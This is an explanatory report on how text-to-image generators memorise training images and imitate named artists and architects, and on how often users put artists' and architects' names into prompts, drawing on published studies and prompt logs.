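Motifs like these can inflate the other measures of style. A cypress could raise an image's CLIP score or make a classifier more likely to label it "Van Gogh", so high match rates for famous artists may partly reflect a few objects. A working illustrator may have no motif as recognisable as the swirling sky for a generator to reproduce.

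### When a name brings out a near-copy

Sometimes a generator goes beyond style and reproduces a particular work that it memorised during training.

For *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues generated an image from each of 9,000 random captions in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used copy-detection software to search 12 million training images for the closest match to each one. About 170 images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, beyond which the researchers saw a lot of copying. Some of these repeated only an object or a background. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher.

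The same team tried prompts that gave a painting's title and its artist's name, for about 20 classical and contemporary artists. The images frequently reproduced known paintings, with varying accuracy. One prompt was "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai". The researchers removed words until only "painting" and "wave" were left, and the wave still resembled Hokusai's. An artist's name can help to produce an image that resembles a famous picture, but it isn't always necessary.

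Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for much closer copies, also in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

1. They found the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data and used their captions as prompts.
2. They generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total.
3. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical, because different starting noise normally produces different pictures.
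4. They compared the flagged images with the training images.

To count as a copy, an image had to be within 0.15 of a training image by this measure:

distance(a, b) = √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. A distance of 0 means the images are identical. The researchers found 94 copies and raised the total to 109 by checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye (the paper's breakdown adds up to 107).

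That is about 0.03% of the captions, far below the 1.88% in the earlier study, even though these captions belonged to the images most likely to be memorised. The main reason is that Somepalli and colleagues counted a reused sofa or background, whereas Nasr and colleagues required almost the whole picture to match.

Few of the extracted images were artworks. Photographs of people made up 58%, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", which named the subject of a photograph rather than its maker, produced an image almost identical to the one on her Wikipedia page. A prompt for a photograph of Barack Obama produced a recognisable face but did not copy any particular photograph.

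### Why duplicates matter

Both teams linked copying to repeated images in the training data. Somepalli and colleagues found that closely matched training images appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random image. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted appeared at least 100 times, although the team had deliberately searched among duplicates.

Models can also copy images that are not duplicated in their training data. Somepalli and colleagues also trained small models on 300 or 3,000 photographs of faces, and these copied their training images although such small sets were unlikely to contain duplicates. Nasr and colleagues tried 500 unusual images from the training data of Imagen, an early Google generator, and extracted three that appeared only once. They found none in Stable Diffusion with the same approach after 10,000 attempts. They extracted 23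 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images in Imagen's training data.

A generator needs many different pictures by an artist to learn their style, but it usually needs many copies of a single picture to memorise it. *The Great Wave* is on many posters and web pages, so it is a likely candidate for memorisation. An illustrator with several hundred works online, each posted once or twice, is probably much more exposed to style imitation than to memorisation.

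Moayeri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 Van Gogh works, each followed by his name, and compared each result with the real painting. Even for Van Gogh, the vast majority of the images were far from duplicates, though elements of his style appeared consistently.

### Copying in later generators

Developers can remove duplicate images before training, but this has not eliminated copying. Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney 4 in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that this method needed far fewer generated images than the earlier attack because it exploits what a model produces in a single step.

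Webster also identified "template verbatims", in which most of a training image reappears but part of it changes. In what looks like an earlier example, Somepalli and colleagues found that adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, with different art on the wall above it. When a shop reuses one photograph to sell many prints, the images are not exact duplicates, so software that removes duplicates may keep them all.

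Newer models may copy less completely. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a template that version 1.4 had memorised. The newer model no longer reproduced the whole image, but it kept recognisable elements, such as a person in a specific pose. The researchers could still trace the result to its source because they already had the original template from the older model. The same check would be harder to run on OpenAI's Images 2.6 or Google's Nano Banana, whose training images are not public.

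## Can generators imitate a named architect?

Image generators can produce pictures in the recognisable style of some well-known architects, but researchers have tested this far less than they have tested imitation of painters. Most of the tests judge exterior views, which show only part of an architect's work.

### The look of a building and its design

An architect's image style consists of the features that a picture can show, such as Hadid's curves. A design also determines how the building works inside, what holds it up and how it fits its site. The American architect Louis Kahn, for instance, separated a building's main rooms from the stairs, ducts and storage that served them. A picture can show concrete walls in Kahn's manner without following that principle.

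| Part of the design | What an exterior picture can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The building's outline from one side | The rooms and the routes between them |
| Structure | Visible columns or a long overhang | Whether the building would stand up |
| Material | The colour and texture of concrete | How builders would make and join the parts |
| Site | Trees, water or a slope | The real plot, its climate and its neighbours |

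Domus (2025), an Italian architecture magazine, described AI images that redesign famous buildings in other architects' styles. In Hadid's style, the Eiffel Tower has flowing surfaces instead of its iron lattice. In the style of the Japanese architect Tadao Ando, the White House is concrete, glass and wood. Making these images did not require planning how the buildings would be used, such as where the White House staff would work.

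The literature review *Generative AI Models for Different Steps in Architectural Design* (2024) treats concept images, 3D forms, plans, façades and structural systems as separate tasks, so success with concept images is weak evidence of success with the others. General-purpose generators can get even something as simple as the number of floors wrong, which Xu, Li and Yang describe as a persistent problem in *Can Generative AI Models Count* (2024).

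Generators can also get scale wrong. *Fantasy on Demand* reports an attempt to recreate The Line from a description. The Line is a planned Saudi city with mirrored walls 500 metres high and 170 kilometres long, but the structures in the images often looked far too small.

A generator can draw a floor plan with walls and doors that look right, but a workable design also needs rooms that connect, have usable sizes and fit inside the building. Ready-made versions of Stable Diffusion often got proportion, scale and functional organisation wrong. *From Text to Blueprint* (2024) describes a process in which the architect specifies the number, size, function and relative positions of the rooms, then treats the generated plan as a starting point. Hadid's name supplies none of these details, so the Oulu student's Hadid prompt left them all to DALL-E 2.

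The evidence on current generators is indirect. *GenOlympiad* (2026) used a set of difficult general image tasks to test whether a language model could improve results by rewriting the prompts. Rewriting raised the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 from 14.9 to 33.0 overall, but helped very little with spatial and 3D reasoning. Better prompts may therefore not be enough to fix a bad plan.

*Blueprint-Bench* (2025) tests plans more directly by asking models to draw a home's floor plan from photographs of its interior. For its worst-case baseline, models drew typical floor plans without seeing any photographs. A plan can evidently look normal without matching a particular building. Neither benchmark tests plans in a named architect's style, so it remains an open question whether current generators can produce such plans.

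### Tests that used architects' names

The most direct test of architects' names used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers asked for a residential house inspired by each of 20 internationally known architects, and left out other words about the architect's style. They generated more than 10,000 images and scored a random 100 for each architect:

similarity = CLIP score of the generated image / average CLIP score of images of the architect's real projects

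A CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. An image passed if its similarity was at least 90%.

Most images failed for eight of the architects: Ando, Shigeru Ban, Luis Barragán, Kahn, Le Corbusier, I. M. Pei, Renzo Piano and the Japanese studio SANAA. Their names tended to produce generic Western houses. Hadid and the Catalan architect Antoni Gaudí were not among the eight.

This split may arise because Hadid's and Gaudí's unusual forms are easier to recognise than plain concrete, which many architects have used. Fame does not explain it, since Le Corbusier is one of the best-known architects of the twentieth century. The scores are uncertain because the generator and the judge both relied on CLIP, as in Casper and colleagues' test of artists.

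The researchers then fine-tuned the model for each of the eight architects, using about 165 images for SANAA. They showed 21 architecture professionals pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model. The professionals chose the fine-tuned image as the better match for a written description of the architect's style about 95% of the time. This is a large improvement, but the original model had done poorly, and the professionals did not judge whether the images could pass for the architect's real work. The training pictures were photographs of whole façades, so the model had no floor plans to learn from.

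Other tests give the generator help that an ordinary prompt would not. *Sketch-to-Architecture* (2024) fine-tuned a model on several styles, including those of Hadid and Frank Gehry, the architect of the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. Its pictures therefore cannot show how an unmodified generator responds to either name.

To test whether Stable Diffusion could imitate Gaudí's style, researchers fine-tuned it on 3,000 images and guided it with outlines and depth information from his drawings for the Crypt of Colònia Güell, near Barcelona. They chose four results for their resemblance to his work, and 990 university students rated these alongside four images of his real designs. Gaudí's designs scored higher for authenticity in three of the four comparisons, although the researchers thought the differences had little practical importance. Because his drawings supplied much of the form, the test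 is almost no help in judging the effect of his name.

In *Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Personalized Sustainable Architectural Design*, Sheta (2025) prompted the tool GizAI with words about beauty, then added an architectural movement and an architect's name. Sheta reports that Hadid's name made the building more asymmetrical and complex, while the name of the Spanish architect Santiago Calatrava made it more sculptural. The paper shows the images but does not measure the changes, and some of them could be ordinary variation between generated images.

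### Asking Midjourney to describe its own buildings

Ploennigs and Berger (2023), in *Generative AI and the History of Architecture*, included architects' names in a larger test of 30 architectural styles, from Ancient Egyptian to Brutalism:

1. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the styles, the architects associated with each one and some descriptive terms.
2. They wrote three prompts for each style, each with a different architect, in the form "Building in [style] architecture by [architect], [terms]".
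3. They generated four images from each prompt with Midjourney 5, or 360 in total.
4. They put every image through Midjourney's "describe" feature, which suggests four prompts for a picture, and collected 1,440 descriptions.

Changing the architect sometimes changed the kind of building in the picture, but the descriptions almost never mentioned an architect. Ploennigs and Berger therefore left architects out of the rest of their analysis. They give no count for either observation.

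The missing names do not prove that the architects had no influence on the images. The describe feature, which turns a picture back into words, can fail to name a style that is clearly present. All four descriptions of one Art Deco image named the style, but none did for an image in the Gupta style of ancient India, and two mentioned Art Nouveau instead. The feature may also be more likely to name a style than to name a person.

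The changes in the buildings are weak evidence that the names worked. Two images from the same prompt can show different buildings, and the study does not report using the same starting noise to rule this out. Some names could not have worked because ChatGPT had invented several architects, particularly for styles such as Gupta and Khmer, whose real architects are unknown. The study also gives no separate result for Hadid, the architect Midjourney users named most often.

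### Imitating architects from descriptions

*ArchiLense* (Zhong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked people to recognise architects from generated images. The study started with 1,765 pictures of buildings by ten architects, including Hadid, Le Corbusier, Frank Lloyd Wright and Wang Shu. A vision-language model described the pictures, and GPT-4 compared the descriptions of different architects' work to find distinguishing features.

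The system then scored each proposed feature, y, by how much better it fitted architect A's pictures than architect B's:

S(y) = Σ θ(x, y) over A's pictures − Σ θ(x, y) over B's pictures

Here θ(x, y) is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for picture x and description y. A high score means the description fits A's buildings and not B's. The researchers generated new images from the selected descriptions, using a generator that the paper does not identify.

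Twenty doctoral students in architecture and five senior architects matched the images to the ten architects with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The images appear to have been based on descriptions rather than names, since the descriptions left out the architects' identities, but the paper does not print the full prompts to confirm this.

If no names were used, the result suggests that a user can get some architects' styles by describing them. It does not show how well a generator would respond to the name "Zaha Hadid" alone.

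The short list also made the task easier. A rater who saw white walls and large windows could choose Richard Meier, an American architect known for white buildings, without thinking the image was a convincing Meier. The raters gave the images an average of 4.62 out of 5 for consistency with the descriptions, not with the architects' real buildings.

Many of the words that distinguished the architects referred to visible materials and parts, such as "glass" for Ludwig Mies van der Rohe and "staircase" for Le Corbusier. A generator can add a staircase to a picture without reproducing the way Le Corbusier used one to organise a house. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to analyse whether the spaces were authentic.

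### Common and rare architectural terms

Magrill, Gornstein and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture inside the mirage*, had specialists check generated images for accuracy, but none of the prompts named an architect. In January 2025, the researchers gave 30 prompts to Adobe Firefly, DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 3, Microsoft Image Generator and Midjourney. Twenty prompts asked for a building in a particular style, such as Byzantine or Art Deco, and ten asked for an architectural element, such as a Doric capital, the plain top of a type of Greek column.

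Two architectural historians scored the 600 images, a total that includes four Firefly failed to produce. They judged 42% accurate overall, with rates from 32% for Microsoft's generator to 52% for Imagen 3.

Common prompts produced an average of 2.05 accurate images out of four, compared with 0.76 for rare ones, but the rare group had only five prompts. These included the banded column and the pendentive, a curved surface that helps support a dome, so part of the gap may come from the difficulty of drawing exact details. Magrill and colleagues also based rarity on how prevalent a term is in architectural history, not on how many training images had it in their captions.

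Architects' names may follow the same pattern, with Hadid's name working better than the name of an architect known only locally. This would fit the imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues estimated for artists. But the 2.7-fold difference should not be applied to names, because a style such as Art Deco covers thousands of buildings by many people, while an architect may have only a few dozen.

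The generators' errors may be more relevant to architects than the overall scores. About 95% of the images of Corinthian capitals, which have elaborate carved leaves, were accurate, compared with 5% for the simpler Doric and Ionic capitals. The generators made many of the simpler capitals look Corinthian. A generator that adds ornament this way could imitate Ando's or Mies's plain buildings less accurately than Gaudí's ornate ones.

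In the Byzantine images, too, generators sometimes got the façade decoration right but had difficulty arranging the building's volumes to follow a Byzantine plan.

### Does a name produce an existing building?

None of these studies systematically checked whether an architect's name makes a generator reproduce one of that architect's buildings. The closest evidence comes from a prompt that named a style. When Magrill and colleagues asked for a building in the International Style, several generators produced what looked like versions of the Villa Savoye, Le Corbusier's white house on thin columns outside Paris. These versions had extra floors, although the real house has two storeys.

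Memorisation is one possible cause. Another is that the generators strongly associated the International Style with one of its most famous examples, much as Van Gogh's name can add a swirling sky to an unrelated scene. Gehry's name might similarly produce the metal curves of the Guggenheim in Bilbao, but this is a guess.

The usual searches for memorised images could miss a copied building because they look for a close match to a training picture. An image of the Villa Savoye from a new angle might not match any photograph, but the building could still be recognisable, which could matter for copyright in the building itself. To find such copies, researchers would need to test prompts for many architects without naming their buildings, and use judges who know the architects' work well enough to recognise a real building with a floor added.

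## How often do users name artists, and which ones?

The clearest count comes from Su and colleagues. In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, they found that 25.5% named at least one artist, with 14.7% naming one and 10.8% naming more than one.

Two names appeared in 4.8% of the prompts and three in 2.5%, which leaves 3.5% with four or more. Prompts with more than one name have a large effect on any ranking of artists, because they supplied about two-thirds of the mentions in the sample (at least 3,100, compared with 1,470 from prompts with a single name).

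The sample came from JourneyDB, a dataset that Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) built by downloading images and prompts from Midjourney's public Discord channel. They do not say when users wrote the prompts, but some of their examples include the setting for version 4, which Midjourney first released in November 2022, according to *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024). The *JourneyDB* paper came out in July 2023, so most of the prompts probably date from late 2022 and the first half of 2023.

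The true rate for Midjourney at that time could have been lower. Sun and colleagues kept only high-resolution images, so most were probably pictures a user had liked enough to enlarge. People who work hard on their prompts may name artists more often. The dataset also leaves out prompts that included an uploaded picture.

Artists' names are also hard to count accurately. One JourneyDB prompt asks for the actress Amanda Seyfried as a forest witch in the "style of mignola+diterlizzi+vess". A correct count would recognise three illustrators from their surnames and ignore Seyfried. Su and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3, to find artists' names when they prepared prompts for their experiments. They probably used it for this count too, but they give no error rate.

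### From Greg Rutkowski to Wes Anderson

McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) compared three prompt logs in *No Longer Trending on Artstation* to see how requests changed over time. Two came from mid-2022, when Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were new to the public (the paper gives conflicting dates for both logs). The researchers collected the third themselves from Midjourney's public channels over 16 days in October and November 2023.

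They removed unusable records and the repeats that appear when a user enlarges or varies an image, then used spaCy, a free language-processing library, to find people's names. The percentages below are shares of the prompts that mentioned a name, and the last column gives the total for the top ten artists.

| Log | Prompts | Users | Most-named artist | Top ten combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 1,528,513 | 10,173 | Greg Rutkowski, 9.58% | 17.8% |
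| Midjourney, 2022 | 145,080 | 1,681 | Craig Mullins, 4.10% | 15.5% |
| Midjourney, 2023 | 936,589 | 34,429 | Wes Anderson, 0.51% | 3.0% |

In 2022, nearly all of the most frequently named artists made fantasy, comic or game art. Mullins, for instance, is an American digital painter and concept artist. The illustrators James Jean and Lois van Baarle followed Rutkowski in the Stable Diffusion log, with 1.43% and 1.12%.

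The 2023 list was much more varied. Anderson, the film director, came just ahead of the fantasy illustrator Frank Frazetta, and the rest of the top ten included Yayoi Kusama, Tim Burton, Alphonse Mucha, two American abstract artists and an architect. McCormack and colleagues attribute the change to a larger and more mainstream group of users. Three-quarters of the 2023 users entered fewer than 15 prompts during the collection period.

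The most-named artist's share could fall from 9.58% to 0.51% even if people named artists just as often. Suppose 1,000 prompts contain an artist's name in each of two years. If 96 of them name Rutkowski in the first year and no artist appears in more than five in the second, the top share falls from 9.6% to at most 0.5%. McCormack and colleagues do not report what share of all prompts contained a name, which is needed to tell whether naming declined.

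The headline comparison also involves two different generators. Comparing the two Midjourney logs is fairer, and the top artist's share still fell by a factor of eight between them. Requests evidently spread over more names, although some of the fall could come from more users asking for pictures of celebrities in 2023. SpaCy detects the names of people of any kind, so those extra requests would lower every artist's share.

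Naming may well have declined too. The average prompt shrank from 150 characters in the 2022 Midjourney log to 101 in 2023, which leaves less room for a list of artists. This is weak evidence, since users could have cut other words.

The lower places in the 2023 list are not very reliable. Tenth place would have required only about 2,150 prompts even if every prompt in the log had mentioned a name, and the busiest user wrote 3,666, so one enthusiast could have put the painter William Baziotes in the top ten. The sculptor David Smith, also on the list, shares his name with many other people.

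SpaCy may also miss artists whose names do not look like personal names. The Chinese digital artist known as WLOP appears in none of the three top tens, but was the most-named illustrator in a later Midjourney count that searched for specific words.

Many users ask for a style without naming a person. When McCormack and colleagues searched for phrases containing "style", they found "pixar", "anime" and "manga" among the most popular, along with titles such as the Japanese series *Banana Fish*. A count of personal names does not include the people behind these works.

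### Counts from other sites

CivitAI is a website where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion and the pictures they make with them. For *Civiverse*, De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) collected 6.5 million images posted there, with their prompts. They also used spaCy, but divided each artist's count by the total number of prompts, including those with no name.

| Period | Greg Rutkowski | Top ten combined |
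|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | 0.78% | 2.0% |
| November–December 2023 | 1.12% | 3.6% |
| January–February 2024 | 0.68% | 3.0% |
| March–April 2024 | 0.48% | 2.1% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 9.58% from the 2022 Stable Diffusion log, which is a share of only the prompts that mentioned someone. Rutkowski was in 4.8% of all prompts in that log if half of them mentioned someone, and in 2.4% if a quarter did. Either figure is well above his share on CivitAI.

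Rutkowski led until spring 2024, when a digital artist called Personalami overtook him with 0.52%. His share had more than halved since the end of 2023, but the site was growing so fast that the number of prompts with his name, which may matter more to him, probably did not fall. About 13,600 prompts named him in November and December, and around 15,000 did in March and April if nearly every image had a prompt.

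CivitAI's users are not typical of people who make AI images. The site rated 55% of the October 2023 images above PG-13, and by April 2024 the figure was 73%. Users can also apply small fine-tuned add-ons, so some pictures may imitate an artist the prompt doesn't name.

On Artbreeder, another image-making site, users had a different favourite, the Russian illustrator Ilya Kuvshinov. *Stylebreeder* (Zheng, Simsar and colleagues, 2024) collected 1.8 million prompts and 6.8 million images that users made there between July 2022 and May 2024. Kuvshinov appeared in 208,000 prompts, and the Japanese video-game artist Akihiko Yoshida in 81,000.

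Kuvshinov's name could be in 11.6% of the prompts, a larger share than Rutkowski's in any of the other logs. But users often make several images from one prompt, and Zheng and colleagues do not say whether they counted such a prompt once or once per image. If they counted it once per image, Kuvshinov's share was about 3%. Either way, the sites differ too much for any single log to represent all users.

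### Kapwing's count on Midjourney

The most recent large count is *The Most-Used Prompts For AI Videos and Images*, published by Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software. Researchers chose 897 keywords in eight categories, including artists, illustrators, film directors, cities and fast-food chains, and recorded how many prompts on Midjourney's Discord contained each one. They took the artists' names from Midlibrary, a catalogue of styles for Midjourney users. The figures run to August 2025.

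Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney* includes several counts that are not in the text of Kapwing's article. The table combines counts from both articles.

| Name | Kapwing's category | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alphonse Mucha | Artist | 230,794 |
| WLOP | Illustrator | 166,415 |
| Greg Rutkowski | Illustrator | 134,695 |
| Rembrandt | Artist | 128,143 |
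| Wes Anderson | Director | 92,378 |
| Leonardo da Vinci | Artist | 61,259 |
| Norman Rockwell | Artist | 57,583 |
| Tim Burton | Director | 57,000 |

This ranking is incomplete. The Taiwanese illustrator Krenz Cushart, for example, came third in his category and ahead of Leonardo, but neither article states his total.

Kapwing says that the 897 keywords "appeared in 4,929,594 prompts". On that wording, the total leaves out every prompt that contained none of the keywords, so it can't be used to calculate the share of Midjourney prompts that named Mucha. Creative Bloq instead describes the total as the number of prompts that Kapwing searched, which would put Mucha in 4.7% of them.

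Kapwing's wording is also more plausible because Ploennigs and Berger's 2022 log alone held about 40 million Midjourney prompts. Mucha's 230,794 would be less than 0.6% of that number, and Midjourney users have written many more prompts since.

The raw counts may also be too high. Midjourney's bot repeats the prompt when a user enlarges or varies a picture, and Kapwing does not say whether it removed these repeats. McCormack and colleagues kept only a third of the records in their 2023 log after removing repeats and unusable entries.

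A list of chosen keywords has other limits:

- It cannot find a popular artist whom the researchers left out.
- Its results depend on spelling. A search for "Alphonse Mucha" misses "Mucha" alone, and a search for "Mucha" also finds the Spanish word for "much".
- Without dates for the individual prompts, it cannot show whether a name is becoming more or less popular. Many of Rutkowski's mentions could be from 2022.

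Kapwing's count is still good evidence that Midjourney users have named some artists in a very large number of prompts. Mucha's name appeared in more prompts than "New York" (156,598) or "Star Wars" (160,495).

The ranking differs from that in McCormack and colleagues' 2023 log, where Anderson's share was about twice Mucha's. Kapwing's search probably covers a much longer period. Users also often type names in lower case, as in "alphonse mucha art style", and name-finding software can miss them.

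### Why people add names

The obvious reason to name an artist is to get the artist's style. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (Asadchy and Schich, 2024) describes names as a way to bring in an artist's colours, brushwork, facial features and costumes all at once. Typing "Mucha" is much quicker than describing flowing hair, floral borders and heavy outlines, and a user may not know the words for those features.

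Naming several artists can also produce a style that belongs to no single artist. Some users who name three or four may want this, but the logs do not record their intentions.

In other prompts, users included a name to improve the picture. Early users believed that certain phrases made any image better. The most common phrase in the 2022 Stable Diffusion log was "highly detailed", and "trending on artstation", which refers to a portfolio site for commercial artists, was fourth. McCormack and colleagues point out that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended such phrases, and that the first versions needed them to produce good images.

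Oppenlaender observed that users often added Rutkowski's name, too, to make images look more polished. This would help to explain why an illustrator of dragons and battles was named far more often than any other artist in 2022. By late 2023, "trending on artstation" was no longer among the ten most common phrases on Midjourney, and newer generators could produce polished images without such additions. Users who had added Rutkowski's name only for polish had less reason to keep doing so.

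McCormack and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that gives some support to the belief that artists' names improve results. In that analysis, prompts with higher ratings tended to be longer and to include artists' names. But experienced users may write longer prompts, name more artists and get better results for other reasons.

According to Kapwing, Midjourney used to advise people to "try invoking unique artists to get a unique style", and removed the advice after artists sued.

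Some users copied a prompt that already contained a name, or ran a default prompt that did, such as Disco Diffusion's. Public Discord channels make copying easy because everyone can see each other's prompts and the resulting images.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured repetition in the CivitAI prompts. Each month, 40% to 50% of submissions were exact duplicates. After removing these, they compared the first 20 words of about 2.5 million of the remaining prompts and found that two-thirds closely matched at least one other prompt.

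Much of this was people reusing their own prompts. Users who repeated themselves every month wrote 77% of the near-matches. Some formulas did spread, and 9,003 users wrote versions of the most common one, which combined a blonde girl with phrases such as "masterpiece" and "best quality". Copying can spread an artist's name, but on CivitAI it mostly spread other wording, and none of the three most common formulas named an artist.

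Asadchy and Schich also found that some users in the 2022 Stable Diffusion log put the word "commission" next to an artist's name, apparently believing this made using the name more ethical. The word has no legal effect, and the artist receives no commission.

### Who the named artists are

The artists at the top of these lists are mostly men, and most live or lived in the United States. The table shows the make-up of the three top-ten lists in McCormack and colleagues' study.

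| Log | Women | Based in the US | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Midjourney, 2022 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Midjourney, 2023 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The US figure for Midjourney in 2022 includes Albert Bierstadt, a landscape painter whom the researchers list under both Germany and the United States. Van Baarle, who is Dutch, was the only woman in the 2022 lists. Kusama and the American painter Gertrude Abercrombie joined the list in 2023.

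The artists on the CivitAI lists were also mostly men. The few women included the photographer Flora Borsi and Maria Sibylla Merian, who painted insects and plants in the seventeenth century.

It is hard to say how much users' preferences caused this imbalance. Men are over-represented in museums and art books, and a generator can imitate only the artists who appear often enough in its training data. None of these studies compared the names in prompts with the artists a generator could imitate, which would help separate users' preferences from the limits of the training data. Language probably contributed to the American lead, since more than 99% of the prompts in each log were in English.

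The subject of a picture might also affect which artist users name. Asadchy and Schich looked for words that distinguished prompts for pictures of men from those for pictures of women. The name of Liam Sharp, a comic-book artist known for *Wonder Woman*, was associated with women, and that of the portraitist Guy Denning with men. But four artists, including Cushart, appear on both the list for men and the list for women, so the pattern is weak.

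Whether the named artists are alive matters more for the dispute over named prompts, because only living artists can lose work to an imitation. In the 2022 logs, 17 of the 20 most-named artists were alive when the researchers wrote, and most of those 17 were working illustrators. By 2023 the list was evenly split between living and dead artists. This fits the arrival of casual users, who are more likely to have heard of a famous painter than of a concept artist.

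Kapwing's results include both living and dead artists. Mucha died in 1939, but the three most-named illustrators are all alive, and each appeared in more prompts than Leonardo, Klimt or Dalí. Dead artists may be more common further down the rankings. Su and colleagues started from 400 names that Stable Diffusion users often typed and chose 100 for their main experiments. They classed 55 of the 100 artists as in the public domain, with a cut-off of 95 years after death. They chose the names partly by hand, so the proportion among all named artists could differ.

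### The missing logs of 2025 and 2026

No public prompt log from 2025 or 2026 appears to allow a count like JourneyDB's. Kapwing's figures include prompts from 2025 but do not separate them from older ones or give a rate. All the counts above come from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and sites built around Stable Diffusion, because those users worked in public. McCormack and colleagues could not include DALL-E or Adobe Firefly because their owners keep the prompts private.

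The biggest gap in the data is for chat-based generators such as ChatGPT and Gemini. In spring 2025, social media filled with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, most of them from ChatGPT. There was no public record of how many people typed the studio's name, uploaded a photograph or asked for something similar in other words.

The habits of 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to how people prompt these newer systems. Some recent models respond weakly to artists' names, which gives people less reason to type them. But chat-based generators have attracted many people who never learned the old prompt formulas, and they may find a famous name the easiest way to explain what they want. The rate could have risen or fallen since the JourneyDB prompts, and only the companies have the data to measure it.

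## How often do users name architects and designers, and why?

Users name architects in about 0.7% of Midjourney prompts. In a 2022 study, Ploennigs and Berger searched about 40 million prompts for the names of 941 well-known architects listed on Wikipedia, and found at least one name in 263,041 prompts.

By comparison, Su and colleagues found an artist's name in 25.5% of their Midjourney sample. The gap is too large to come only from differences in method, but its exact size is uncertain. Su and colleagues' sample consisted mostly of pictures that users had chosen to enlarge, while Ploennigs and Berger looked only for names on a fixed list. Most Midjourney prompts also have nothing to do with buildings, so it helps to look separately at how often people name an architect when they want a picture of a building.

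### The rate among architectural prompts

Ploennigs and Berger classed 2.6 million of the prompts as architectural, which gives a second and much higher rate:

263,041 / 40,000,000 = 0.0066, or about 0.7% of all prompts

263,041 / 2,600,000 = 0.101, or about 10% of architectural prompts

The 10% is inflated because the names were also used to select the prompts. A prompt counted as architectural if it contained "architect", "interior" or "exterior" design, one of 38 keywords such as "building" or "facade", or the name of a listed architect. A request for a portrait "by michelangelo" therefore counted because of the name alone, while "a cottage by a lake" did not count.

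If half of the 263,041 named prompts contained no architectural word except the name, removing them would leave about 131,500 named prompts among 2.47 million, or 5.3%. The actual share of such prompts is unknown. The search also used keywords such as "window" and "floor", which lower the rate by letting in many pictures that are not about architecture.

Ploennigs and Berger (2023) repeated the count with a larger log in *Analysing the Usage of AI Art Tools for Architecture* and then with a third log in their study of architectural history.

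| Log | Classed as architectural | Containing "architect", "interior" or "exterior" design | Naming a listed architect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 million prompts, 2022 | 2.6 million (6.8%) | 1 million (2.6%) | 263,041 (0.7%) |
| 58 million prompts, year to 30 January 2023 | 3.81 million (6.6%) | 1.54 million (2.6%) | 419,487 (0.7%) |
| 101 million prompts, 2023 study | 11.7 million (11.5%) | 2.6 million (2.6%) | No total given |

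The logs of 40 million and 58 million prompts probably overlap heavily, so their similar rates do not confirm each other. In the log of 101 million, the share of prompts classed as architectural nearly doubled, but the share containing the most explicit terms stayed at 2.6%. Ploennigs and Berger do not explain the difference. There is also no total for architects' names, so it is impossible to tell whether naming became more common.

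All these figures include repeat submissions of the same prompt. The log of 58 million prompts contained 3.81 million architectural ones, of which only 992,000 were distinct. A handful of users ran one prompt for a fantastical tree house 2,970 times, probably with a script.

### Zaha Hadid and the false matches

Hadid came first in all three logs. Ploennigs and Berger attribute this to her recognisable style and her likely popularity among people who experiment with AI tools. In the 2022 study, the top ten also included Frank Lloyd Wright, Tadao Ando, Frank Gehry, Kengo Kuma, Peter Zumthor, Antoni Gaudí and Lebbeus Woods, an American known more for visionary drawings than for buildings. By the 2023 study, the Spanish architect Ricardo Bofill had joined the list and Woods had dropped out.

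Architects with a high reputation among their peers did not always rank high. Le Corbusier came 16th in the log of 58 million prompts, behind the Italian architect Carlo Scarpa. Gaudí appeared twice, in 10th place without the accent and in 23rd with it, so combining the two counts might have moved him above 10th.

Some of the most frequent names appeared mostly in prompts that weren't requests for architecture. Michelangelo came second in every log. He designed buildings, but few of the prompts that named him contained an explicit architectural term, so Ploennigs and Berger concluded that users mostly wanted his art. They found the same pattern for William Morris, the Victorian designer best known for wallpaper and textiles.

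The 2023 study also lists "Adam Smith", the name of the eighteenth-century economist. This is probably a slip for Adrian Smith, the American architect of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, whose name appears in the paper on 58 million prompts. But it is doubtful that users who typed "Adrian Smith" meant the architect. Their prompts seldom mentioned architecture, and a British fantasy illustrator with the same name would be a much more typical choice for Midjourney users.

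The search also missed some architects. It required a full name, so it did not count "a gehry museum". When Ploennigs and Berger looked for words that often occurred together in the most explicitly architectural prompts, they found architects who were not on their list, as well as many artists, including the sculptor Anish Kapoor and the painter Gerhard Richter. Evidently, people who want a picture of a building often borrow an artist's style, and a count of architects' names leaves those prompts out.

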